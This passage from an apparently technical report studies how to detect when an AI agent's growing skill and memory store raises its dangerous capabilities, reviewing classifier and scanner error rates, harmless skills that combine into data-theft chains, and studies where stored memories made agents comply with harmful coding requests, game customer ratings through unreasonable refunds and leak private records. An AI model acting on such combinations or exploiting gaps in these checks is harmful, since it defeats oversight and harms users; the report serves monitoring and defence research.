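Raising the account to 0.8 would lower the total from 1.8 to about 0.9, below the limit of 1.5, so the operator would skip the retest. Whether skipping it is right depends on how well someone checked the first and third items against the control. These checks are small capability tests that take much less work than a full reassessment.

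The third question is especially hard in biology, because checking a laboratory procedure takes a laboratory, and checking a dangerous one could itself be dangerous. The scorer would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the user reported that a step worked or came back with the same problem the next day. Memory stores often contain such records, so the notes around a procedure may be better evidence of its value than the procedure itself.

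## Classifying stored items by hazard domain

A content trigger requires scoring each addition for its relevance to each hazard domain. With thousands of additions, an operator would probably use a language model for this. No published experiment seems to have tested a model on exactly this task, but several teams have used models to sort public skills, and their error rates give an idea of what to expect.

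### How HarmfulSkillBench scores a skill

*HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is the study closest to a content trigger. It collected 98,440 skills from two public registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest, and looked for those whose intended use breaks AI companies' rules. It combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies into 21 categories. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons. The other seven cover high-risk work, such as legal, medical and financial advice, which the policies allow only with review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI helped produce the output.

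GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each skill. It received the list of categories and the skill's name, description and section headings, and returned a score between 0 and 1 for every category the skill seemed to violate. The results were averaged over three runs per skill. A skill's overall score was its highest score in any category.

To choose a cut-off, the team drew 500 skills that had scored between 0.50 and 1.00, 50 from each band of 0.05. Two people read each skill's name, description and main file and labelled it harmful or not. They agreed on 93.2% of the skills and settled the rest by discussion. The table shows how well several cut-offs match these labels. Precision is the share of flagged skills that the people labelled harmful, recall is the share of harmful skills that the scorer flagged, and F1 combines the two.

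| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Jiang and colleagues chose 0.60, which flagged 4,858 skills, or 4.93% of the total. The rate was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on Skills.Rest.

### What the 500 labels leave out

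The recall of 0.92 is less reassuring than it looks because it was measured on 500 labelled skills that had all scored at least 0.50. Harmful skills that scored lower could not be counted as misses, which is also why recall is 1.00 at the lowest cut-off. If 74% of the flags were right, the scorer found about 3,600 harmful skills. If 2% of the roughly 93,600 skills below the cut-off were also harmful, it missed about 1,900, and its overall recall was about 66%.

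The sample is useful for choosing between cut-offs above 0.50, but it is weak evidence of how well the scorer separates harmful skills from ordinary ones. Flagging all 500 skills would have given an F1 of 0.79, slightly below the scorer's best of 0.82. Two simpler methods, which compared the wording of each skill with that of the categories, did exactly as well as flagging everything.

A better check is to read a random sample of what the classifier let through. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used models to look for malicious intent in 6,309 skills, and the models judged 5,971 of them benign. The researchers then read every file in a random sample of 140 of the benign skills and found no missed threats. This puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. That still allows for up to about 125 missed threats, which is a lot compared with the 338 skills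 that the models flagged. Showing with the same confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the items it passes would require reading about 3,000 of them without finding a miss.

The scorer in *HarmfulSkillBench* also received only the text that each skill's writer had chosen as a summary, not the instructions or code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills came with code files, which a scorer of this kind would not receive. Writers' own summaries can be poor evidence too. The skill format has an optional field for tools that the agent may use without asking. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills had anything in it, and 59% of those understated what their files could do.

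Reading the whole main file would take little compute. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in a study also titled *Agent Skills*, measured 40,285 skills from a third registry, skills.sh, and found an average length of 1,895 tokens, so 10,000 additions would come to about 19 million tokens, a modest job for a small model. The scorer has to read memories in full, since a one-line note has no headings or description.

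### Policy categories and hazard domains

The categories in *HarmfulSkillBench* serve a different purpose from a content trigger. The table shows how many skills the scorer placed in some of these categories, and a skill can appear in more than one.

| Category | Skills | Relation to the hazard domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 1,134 | Close to cyber offence |
| Privacy violation | 962 | Mostly outside them |
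| Fraud and scams | 926 | Mostly outside them |
| Financial advice | 865 | Outside them |
| Platform abuse, such as bulk fake accounts | 732 | Mostly outside them |
| Weapons | 24 | Mixes biology and chemistry with explosives and rockets |
| Critical infrastructure | 10 | Partly cyber offence |
| Automated AI research | No category | A hazard domain |

At most 1,168 of the 4,858 flagged skills, or 24%, carry a label for cyber attacks, weapons or critical infrastructure. The scorer flagged only 24 skills for weapons and ten for critical infrastructure, and even these counts may be too high. Jiang and colleagues also built a test for agents that needed ten clear examples of each category. For both weapons and critical infrastructure, they used one skill from the registries and wrote the other nine themselves. They don't say why they passed over the other flagged skills, but the most likely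 reason is that few of them clearly broke the rules. The precision of 0.74 is for all the categories together and could be much lower in the ones that matter most here.

A skill can break a usage policy without making an agent more dangerous. One skill in the study uses an established medical scoring system to calculate intensive care patients' risk of death. The scorer flagged it because it didn't require a clinician to review the result. More than a third of the flagged skills (1,683) give high-risk advice of this sort. The study also found that models refuse harmful requests less often when an installed skill already describes the task, which is a change in propensity.

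A skill can also make an agent more dangerous without breaking any policy. Much of the cyber category covers attacks made without the system owner's permission. Agent B's team has permission to attack its own company's network, so a scorer that applied the policy correctly should pass the exploit script, even though it would work just as well against somebody else's network. Similarly, no policy forbids a skill that fixes a difficult step in a legitimate laboratory, or one that runs machine-learning experiments overnight.

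An operator could keep the method and replace the categories with descriptions of the three hazard domains. The published error rates wouldn't carry over, because they measure agreement with people applying a usage policy. Two careful people would probably agree less than 93% of the time on whether an item could raise a particular agent's ability.

### Rare items and false alarms

Most of what agents store is unrelated to any hazard. Ling, Zhong and Huang classified 54.7% of their 40,285 skills as software engineering and the rest under categories such as data analysis, productivity tools and content creation. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, only one skill in about 4,100 received the weapons label. When relevant items are this rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms.

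Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 additions in a month, and ten of them are truly relevant to a hazard domain. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 0.92 and wrongly flags 2% of the other items. The number of flags is then

$$0.92 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 9 + 200 = 209,$$

and only nine of them, or about 4%, are right.

The 2% false-positive rate is hypothetical, but it is not far above the rate *HarmfulSkillBench* implies. If 26% of the 4,858 flags in that paper were wrong, the scorer flagged about 1,260 harmless skills out of roughly 95,000, or 1.3%.

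More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the items is relevant, and the classifier has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table keeps $R$ at 0.92 and $F$ at 2% and changes only how common the relevant items are.

| Share of items that are relevant | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

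Many test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as in the bottom row, so they make a classifier look far more precise than it will be in use. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore also calculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of the text is harmful.

False alarms also spoil the trigger itself, because they build up with the number of items. Take an agent with 100 additions, none of them relevant, and suppose that each wrongly flagged item scores 0.8. Two mistakes are enough to pass the limit of 1.5 used for agents A and B. The chance of at least two mistakes is

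$$1 - 0.98^{100} - 100 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{99} \approx 0.60.$$

The content trigger would fire for most agents that had saved 100 files, so it would act much like a size trigger. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents that each save 100 items in 20 days, a perfect classifier led to 50 retests. This classifier would add nearly 6,000.

The real number would probably be lower, because mistakes tend to cluster. A network administrator's agent might set off a false alarm every week and an accountant's might never do so, so the unnecessary retests would fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles a hazard.

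### Detectors of malicious skills

Registries already run classifiers on the skills they host, but like the scanner in Hermes Agent, these classifiers mainly check for threats to the person who installs a skill. They are still relevant because researchers have measured their errors more carefully than those of any hazard-domain classifier.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best one missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. Malicious skills are rare in practice. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries that found 620 malicious ones. At the same error rates, the best detector would catch about 577 of these and flag about 9,400 harmless skills, so only about 6% of its flags would be right.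 The false-alarm rate on ordinary skills may be lower, because the test included unusually hard benign skills that an earlier dataset had mislabelled as malicious.

Detectors also disagree. ClawHub shows the results of three scanners, which Koc and colleagues compared on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. Koc and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which scanner was right.

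In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two reviewers with software security experience judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, and the reviewers flagged anything that warranted review, which is a wider standard than malice.

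Much of the disagreement comes from what each scanner examines. One of the three, VirusTotal, runs a skill's files through about 70 antivirus engines and similar services. Another, SkillSpector, uses a language model to judge the skill's instructions and the access it requests. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. A hazard-domain scorer that read only instructions would probably also miss abilities contained in code. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's text and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer, but it leaves anything found only in bundled code to a separate analysis.

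A classifier's measured performance also depends on which skills it is tested on. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal's recall changed by 66 points depending on which malicious skills they counted. Of the 703 real malicious skills, 86.3% told the agent to install a fake prerequisite. A hazard-domain classifier tested on many versions of one attack script could similarly fail on a different kind of attack.

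Malicious-skill detectors overlap with a content trigger in one domain, cyber offence. Pandey and colleagues found that about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published offensive security tools. A cyber trigger should catch these tools, so an operator could use a detector's output as an easily obtained extra signal. Nothing comparable exists for biology or AI research.

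### What a second review would change

Reading 209 flagged items closely takes far less work than reading 10,000. Suppose a more careful reviewer keeps the flag on 90% of the relevant items and 5% of the others. About 18 flags remain, eight of them correct, so the share of correct flags rises from 4% to about 45%. The combined false-alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.1%. An agent with 100 harmless additions then has about a 0.5% chance of two or more false alarms, down from 60%, and the 10,000 agents would produce about 46 unnecessary retests instead of nearly 6,000.

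This assumes that the reviewer makes its mistakes independently of the classifier. If an alarming phrase misleads both, the improvement will be smaller. Running the same classifier again doesn't count as a review. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time, and most of the changes involved skills near a threshold. Averaging several runs, as Jiang and colleagues did, reduces this random variation but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

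A more expensive model does not guarantee a better review. In tests by Yang and colleagues, checking a skill with a language model cost between 0.04 and 55 cents. The most accurate combination of detector and model cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. Running the same detector on GPT-5.4 cost 51 cents and produced nearly five times as many false alarms. Even at 55 cents each, reviewing 209 items would cost about 115 dollars, which is affordable. A reviewer improves on the classifier mainly by seeing more information, such as the complete files, related items in the same store, and the agent's results at its last assessment.

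A review can't recover items the classifier missed, and it can discard relevant ones. In the example, the reviewer discards one of the nine relevant items, so recall falls from 92% to 83%. An operator who plans a review should therefore set a low cut-off for the classifier and let the reviewer check the extra flags. In the *HarmfulSkillBench* sample, lowering the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.55 raised recall from 92% to 96% and lowered precision from 74% to 69%.

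Requiring two detectors to agree is simpler but worse. The ClawHub scanners rarely agreed, and a rule requiring all three to agree would have discarded almost everything that any of them found.

### Classifiers for biology and cyber offence

Published error rates for classifiers that sort text or code by biological or cyber hazard are scarce. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that developers use classifiers to screen their models' inputs and outputs, and that people have found low-effort ways to bypass them. This is evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier would mislabel an agent's ordinary notes.

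*BioFirewall* (2026) proposes a screening layer for AI agents that help write genomes. It also reports figures for general-purpose models that had to decide whether to allow stand-ins for toxins and for harmless material. The totals differ because the study left out cases where a model declined to engage or returned an error.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins flagged | Harmless stand-ins flagged |
|---|---|---|
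| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 0 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 29 | 0 of 82 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54 of 69 | 12 of 66 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Three of the five models flagged fewer than 5% of the toxin stand-ins. DeepSeek's model caught 78% but also flagged 18% of the harmless items, which would mean about 1,800 false alarms in 10,000 mostly harmless additions. Newer models, or a classifier trained for the purpose, may do much better, but these results are a reason not to rely on whatever general model is available.

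Two models answered every time, which suggests that there were 100 items of each kind. If so, Opus 4.8 gave no usable answer on 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless items. If an operator counted every non-answer as a flag, Opus 4.8 would have flagged 82 of 100 toxin stand-ins and 18 of 100 harmless items, about as good as DeepSeek's rates. Dropping the non-answers would lose most of the hazardous items. A scoring system therefore has to record when the model refuses to read an item and send that item for review.

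*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Its classifiers had to pick out medical text without also flagging related subjects such as biology. Filtering individual tokens reduced the trained models' medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less loss of biology knowledge. This is partly because documents about one subject often contain a few sentences about another. An agent's store is likely to have the same mixture, such as three lines about an exploit in a long file of meeting notes, which is another reason to score short passages.

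False alarms also matter far less when filtering training data than when triggering a reassessment. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist discarded 8 or 9% of the text with little effect on the model's performance on unrelated subjects. If a content trigger flagged 8% of additions, an agent with 100 harmless items would collect about eight false flags and almost always face a retest.

To get trustworthy error rates, an operator would have to test the classifier on items known to be relevant to a hazard domain, covering many kinds of attack or laboratory work, and on a much larger set of ordinary items from people in neighbouring jobs. The neighbouring jobs matter because a classifier that can tell an exploit script from a recipe may still confuse it with a system administrator's maintenance script.

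### The privacy cost of reading stores

Researchers have studied public skills largely because they can download them. Even in these published files, Koc and colleagues found 387 strings that looked like passwords or access keys, which they removed before releasing their ClawHub data.

Running the classifier on the user's own machine or an employer's servers may not reduce accuracy. The best combination Yang and colleagues tested used Qwen3.6, whose weights anyone can download. However, they ran it on four data-centre processors, and a personal laptop would need a smaller model. Detectors that use only fixed rules need no language model, but the best of those flagged half of the benign skills.

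Review is more intrusive than classification because the reviewer needs the full item and often the files around it. In the example, 200 of the 209 items sent for review are false alarms. These would come disproportionately from nurses, chemists, security staff and students in those fields, so a stranger might read their private notes because of their work or studies. A second model on the same machine could do most of the reviewing, and the operator could ask the user before any person sees the text.

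If everything stays on the user's machine, the operator can't find out how often the classifier is wrong. Measuring recall means reading thousands of items that the classifier passed, almost all of them ordinary private notes. Volunteers could donate their stores, but people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. The operator could also plant hazardous items in artificial stores, which would protect everyone's privacy, but the results would depend on how closely the artificial notes resembled real ones.

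## Harmless items that combine into something harmful

A classifier that scores items one at a time can miss harm that arises only when items are combined, however accurately it scores each one. An agent might hold a note of which server keeps a company's backups, a general script for copying files, and a record of when the administrators are away. Together, these could help it copy the backups unnoticed, but a careful reader would score each item near zero, and the total would also be near zero. Combining items is also an ordinary use of a skill library. Voyager's later programs, for example, called earlier ones.

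### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, with three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, and one rule. An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but an agent with both can reach $f$, which is forbidden. The problem arises only when a rule has at least two prerequisites. If every capability depended on just one other, a combined agent could reach only what one of its parts could already reach. Rules with several prerequisites seem to be common, at least in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks.

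In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about skills. They treat a skill as a set of capabilities and count every sequence in which an agent could use some or all of them. A skill with two capabilities allows four sequences: either one alone, or both in either order. Two such skills with no shared capabilities allow 64 sequences together, only eight of which use a single skill. If the combination is safe, each skill must be safe too, because its sequences are among the 64. But finding each skill safe clears only eight of the 64, so the combination could still be unsafe.

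Most of the other 56 sequences will be harmless or pointless. The theorem shows only that inspecting items separately leaves these sequences unexamined, not how many of them are dangerous.

### Pairs of skills that pass inspection separately

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026; not the team that built Voyager) looked for dangerous combinations among 1,520 real skills from ClawHub. They used text-matching rules to label each skill with up to eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting programs. They forbade ten combinations of abilities, including reading files plus sending data out, which they counted as a risk of data theft. A skill passed inspection if it didn't contain a forbidden combination by itself.

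Only 651 skills passed. They form 211,575 pairs, and the rules flagged 47,075 of these, or 22.25%. About 72% of the flagged pairs combined reading files with sending data.

A flag means that the two skills together appear to have the listed abilities. It doesn't show that an agent would use them to cause harm. To estimate how many flags were right, the team sampled 200, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each one, and a person then decided whether the abilities were real and the harm plausible. The person accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting by how common each combination is, an estimated 18.2% of flags are right, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. If all the flags on a given pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs carry a real risk. The person saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them when the two models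 agreed, so the person's decisions may not have been fully independent.

The forbidden combinations cover data theft, stolen credentials, hidden backdoors and similar harms, which mostly affect the person who installs the skills. None concerns weapons, and the eight abilities are too general to distinguish a laboratory protocol from a recipe.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a flagged pair made harm more likely. They asked six models, three times each, to download and run a program from an outside address, changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a flagged pair. The test measures willingness more than ability, but it shows why a flagged pair needs to be compared with an empty store before anyone counts it as a gain in capability.

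### What happened when agents used the skills together

Other teams did find harm that depended on the combination. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built 150 pairs in which one skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and the other can change it. A run counted as harmful only if the agent changed the same target it had found. This never happened with the first skill alone, and it happened in 1.4% of runs with the second alone. With both skills and an ordinary request, it happened in 33.6% of runs on average across nine models. The single-skill figures are low partly because the definition of harm requires both finding and changing the target. The variation between models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful sequence, while DeepSeek-V4 completed it in 91.5% of runs.

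Zhou and colleagues measured how much the choice of skill pair matters. They drew on 4,000 public skills and eight harmful outcomes, such as stolen credentials, and gave an agent pairs of unmodified skills along with an innocent request. They used 560 pairs from each selection method.

| How the researchers chose the two skills | Pairs that led to the harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| Related in topic to the harm | 7.1% |
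| Together covering what the harm requires | 17.0% |

Three scanners that inspect one skill at a time each passed about 98% of the skills in the last row. The comparison between the last two rows is more useful for a content trigger. Matching by topic found fewer dangerous pairs than matching by requirements, which suggests that a scorer should assess what a store now makes possible as well as which subjects its items mention.

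Confirmed cases in ordinary libraries are much rarer. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) searched 1,587 skills from popular code repositories for paths by which one skill's output could reach another and cause harm. Three analysts reviewed the results and confirmed only two pairs out of about 1.26 million possible ones. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between this result and the 4% estimate. Wang and colleagues count a pair if the two skills have the abilities needed to cause harm together, while Gandhi and colleagues require evidence that information would pass from one to the other.

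A strict definition of a harmful combination can miss many cases. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) compared two methods on 1,062 popular skills. Matching broad risk labels produced 829,462 links between skills, while the team's stricter method produced 13 candidate chains, all of which led to harm in tests on at least one agent. When the researchers tested 500 random links from the broad method, 204 also led to harm on Hermes Agent, but only eight did on OpenCode. The strict method therefore missed many more harmful combinations than it found. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure its recall.

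These are all studies of computer security, and most of the harm falls on the agent's owner. None of them combined items about biology, chemistry or AI research.

### Why the size of the store matters again

If harm can come from pairs, the number of items in a store matters even when each item is harmless. Adding $m$ items to a store of $n$ creates

$$mn + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

new pairs. Ten skills added to the 651 that passed inspection create 6,510 pairs with the old skills and 45 among themselves, or 6,555 in total. The same ten skills added to a library of 100 would create only 1,045. An operator who scores only the additions would miss this, because an old item that evaluators saw at the last assessment can become dangerous when a new one arrives.

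Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in 100,000 is dangerous and that pairs are independent. Ten additions would then have about a 1% chance of creating a dangerous pair in the smaller library and about a 6% chance in the larger one. Xie and colleagues use the same kind of formula but treat it as a rough way to account for risk, since real failures aren't independent. The higher risk in the larger library supports a size trigger that counts new pairs instead of new items, or at least a limit that tightens as the store grows.

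Checking every pair is affordable, but checking every larger set soon becomes impractical. The table's costs are based on a tenth of a cent per check, which is what the most accurate detector in Yang and colleagues' tests cost per skill. Reading several skills together would cost more.

| Skills per set | Sets in a library of 651 | New sets after adding ten skills | Cost of checking the new sets |
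|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211,575 | 6,555 | About $7 |
| 3 | 45.8 million | 2.1 million | About $2,100 |
| 4 | 7.4 billion | 467 million | About $467,000 |

A dangerous combination may have more than four items, and an agent may add ten skills every week. False alarms would be a problem even for pairs. Gandhi and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of the safe sets in its benchmark. At that rate, 6,555 harmless pairs would produce about 90 false alarms. Ordinary pairs may cause fewer, because many of the benchmark's safe sets were designed to resemble risky ones.

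### Scoring the whole store at once

An operator can check the pooled abilities of all the items instead of listing every possible set. Wang and colleagues propose an installation check that combines the abilities of every installed skill and raises an alarm when a new skill completes a forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond and covers sets of any size.

But the check stops triggering once the store has every ability on the list. On ClawHub, 70.5% of skills appear able to send data and 45.6% appear able to read files, so ten skills picked at random would include both abilities more than 99% of the time. The check for data theft would therefore trigger early and never again. Pooling by hazard domain could fail in the same way if the categories were as broad as "knows about networks".

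A language model could instead read the whole store and give it one score per domain. At the average skill length on skills.sh, 651 skills come to about 1.2 million tokens, more than some models can use well. Shortlisting items by subject would make the job manageable but could drop a file converter or a calendar note that completes a harmful set. A model can also misjudge a set that it reads together. When Gandhi and colleagues gave a model small sets of skills without further help, it caught 98.4% of the risky sets but flagged 55% of the safe ones. Their full detector maps how each skill's output can reach another, then checks each alarm against the files. It caught 99.6% of the risky sets with a 1.4% false-alarm rate.

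### Tracking which prerequisites are covered

A more targeted method starts from the hazardous task and lists what it requires. Spera's framework provides a way to do the bookkeeping. The operator writes down rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one", then starts from what the agent has and applies the rules until nothing new appears. The result, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for an agent with capabilities $A$, is everything the agent can reach. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list, so nobody has to examine millions of sets. Spera also defines the acquisition distance to a goal $g$, the smallest number of further capabilities that would bring it within reach:

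$$\delta(g, A) = \min\{|S| : g \in \mathrm{cl}(A \cup S)\}.$$

Suppose a simulated break-in has five necessary steps: getting in, gaining administrator rights, reaching the right server, avoiding the alarms and copying the data. The model can reliably do three of them, and at the last assessment the store supplied a fourth, so the distance was 1, meaning one step was missing. If a new note supplies the fifth step, the distance falls to 0 and the operator should retest, even if the note would have scored low on its own. If the missing step depends on two separate notes, a rule with two prerequisites can express that.

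Similar lists already exist for other purposes. *SkillFocus* (2026), a method for improving ordinary skills, reads task descriptions and builds a table showing which capabilities each task requires. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the risk of an agent copying itself without permission into three parts: the environment, the source of the threat and the capabilities needed. Those capabilities include coding, reasoning and following instructions, which are much too broad to show that one new note has filled a gap.

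The method depends on the quality of the list. An agent may find a route that nobody wrote down, and the calculation would then show it as still some distance from a task it can already do. Capabilities are also rarely all or nothing. For example, an agent may complete a step one time in five. In biology, a detailed list of the missing steps would itself be hazardous information, so an operator probably couldn't publish it or place a copy on every user's machine.

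### Looking at what the agent loads, and testing it

Items can combine only if they reach the model. An operator could log which ones the agent loads during each task and have a scorer read them together. Eight retrieved skills contain 247 possible sets of two or more, but the scorer would read all eight once instead of reading each set separately. Each group also comes with a task that shows how the items fit together.

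The log records only past use. If an accountant's agent has never loaded two files together, the scorer will never evaluate them together, but a later user could ask for both by name. Skills can also combine across sessions. One of the two pairs that Gandhi and colleagues confirmed involved a skill that searches past conversations, so text from an earlier session could affect how the agent later used a different skill. The log would therefore have to record what the agent writes down as well as what it loads.

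Testing behaviour directly avoids having to guess which items matter. Under Zhou and colleagues' theorem, if an agent cannot do a task with its whole store, it cannot do the task with any smaller part of the store, so one set of tests covers every combination of items. The theory assumes that the agent can use everything it has stored, so evaluators still need runs with the relevant items placed directly in the model's instructions. The list of prerequisites can help them choose which items to include.

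A full round of such tests is a reassessment, so it can't signal that one is due, but a smaller set could. The operator could keep a few automated tasks that each require several prerequisites at once, and run them on a copy of the store each time it grows by about 40%, which doubles the number of possible pairs. These tasks would detect only the combinations their designers thought to require.

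## Agents followed over many tasks as their stores grow

Most of the experiments so far compare an agent that has a store with the same agent when it has no store or a larger one. A few teams have followed agents through long sequences of tasks and tested them as their stores filled. These studies mainly measured conduct, such as whether an agent refused a harmful request or leaked a secret, and none included a dangerous-capability test. They still help in choosing a trigger because they show how suddenly a store can change an agent and what kind of item causes the change.

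### Memories of ordinary successes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) had a coding agent work on real software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies it drew from them. They then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the saved strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, carried out 20.6%, and tried but failed to carry out the remaining 25%.

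The fall in refusals is a change in behavior. The rise in harmful programs may not be a gain in ability, because an agent that refuses nearly every request gives almost no evidence of what it could write. The memories may only have uncovered an ability the model already had.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the feedback they received, and was followed by a new request. On average, the models gave an unsafe response in 71.8% of cases, usually by repeating whatever had received good feedback. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The same models gave no unsafe responses without the histories.

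The team also followed a customer service agent, built on the older model Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds of simulated work and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent's conduct was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

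An operator who retested this agent every 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong at round 50 and learned of the problem only at round 100. A content trigger for hazard domains would have missed it, because a refund adds no dangerous ability. The evidence is one run with ten test requests, so the collapse may have been less sharp than it looks. In the same paper, models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually over 200 training steps, which periodic tests would catch more easily.

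Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. Refusals of harmful coding requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The size of the change from one instruction further suggests that the memories had altered what the agents were inclined to do.

### The same cases on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeats the 40 cases on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since been replaced. It compares each model with and without memory but doesn't follow any of them over time. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so it is not an independent check. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over the 11 models.

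| Setting | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

In the no-memory control, 10 of the 11 models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases. Memory therefore accounts for only part of the final rate of unsafe behavior in sales, but for nearly all of it in customer service.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases, with or without memory. The same stored histories greatly changed most agents but did not affect this one, so an operator could not have predicted the effect on a given agent by reading the store alone.

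The report also contains contrary evidence that a growing store can improve an agent's conduct if the material is right. For 48 hours, agents that could rewrite their own instruction files took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages. All four resisted at least as well as before, and the weakest fell for ten attacks instead of 16. The likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site discussed safety.

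The Moltbook agents also saved what they learned in six places, including log files, Python code and their instruction files. An operator who took snapshots of only the skill folder and the memory file would have missed much of it.

### Fixed questions and a growing memory

Following an agent over time can mislead about how memory affects its safety. *Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, shows this with the archived mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Over 20 months, unsafe replies accumulated for an email agent with memory, but also for one without, as Enron neared collapse and the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

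The researchers therefore held the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They replayed the first 200 messages of a stream, froze the agent's memory so it could save nothing new, and asked 40 questions. They repeated this after 400 messages, 600 and so on. They also put each question to the agent without memory. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with details from another patient's file.

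One study tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. With most designs, violations became more common as the stored history grew. On the invented streams, designs that searched widely through the whole history reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. Most of the trend remained when the messages were shuffled, so it depended mainly on what the agent had stored and less on the order of arrival.

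These rates overstate how often violations occur, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot run and the model that judged the replies made many mistakes. A random set of questions showed the same trend at lower rates. When a person checked a sample of the judge's results, only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't depend on how much the agent has stored, so they can't explain the upward trend. That may not be entirely true, because in some cases the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, which could happen more often as the agent stores more data about each person.

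This experiment measured conduct, although the conduct depended on stored facts, since an agent without memory cannot leak a record it doesn't hold.

#### Harmless notes that made an agent careless

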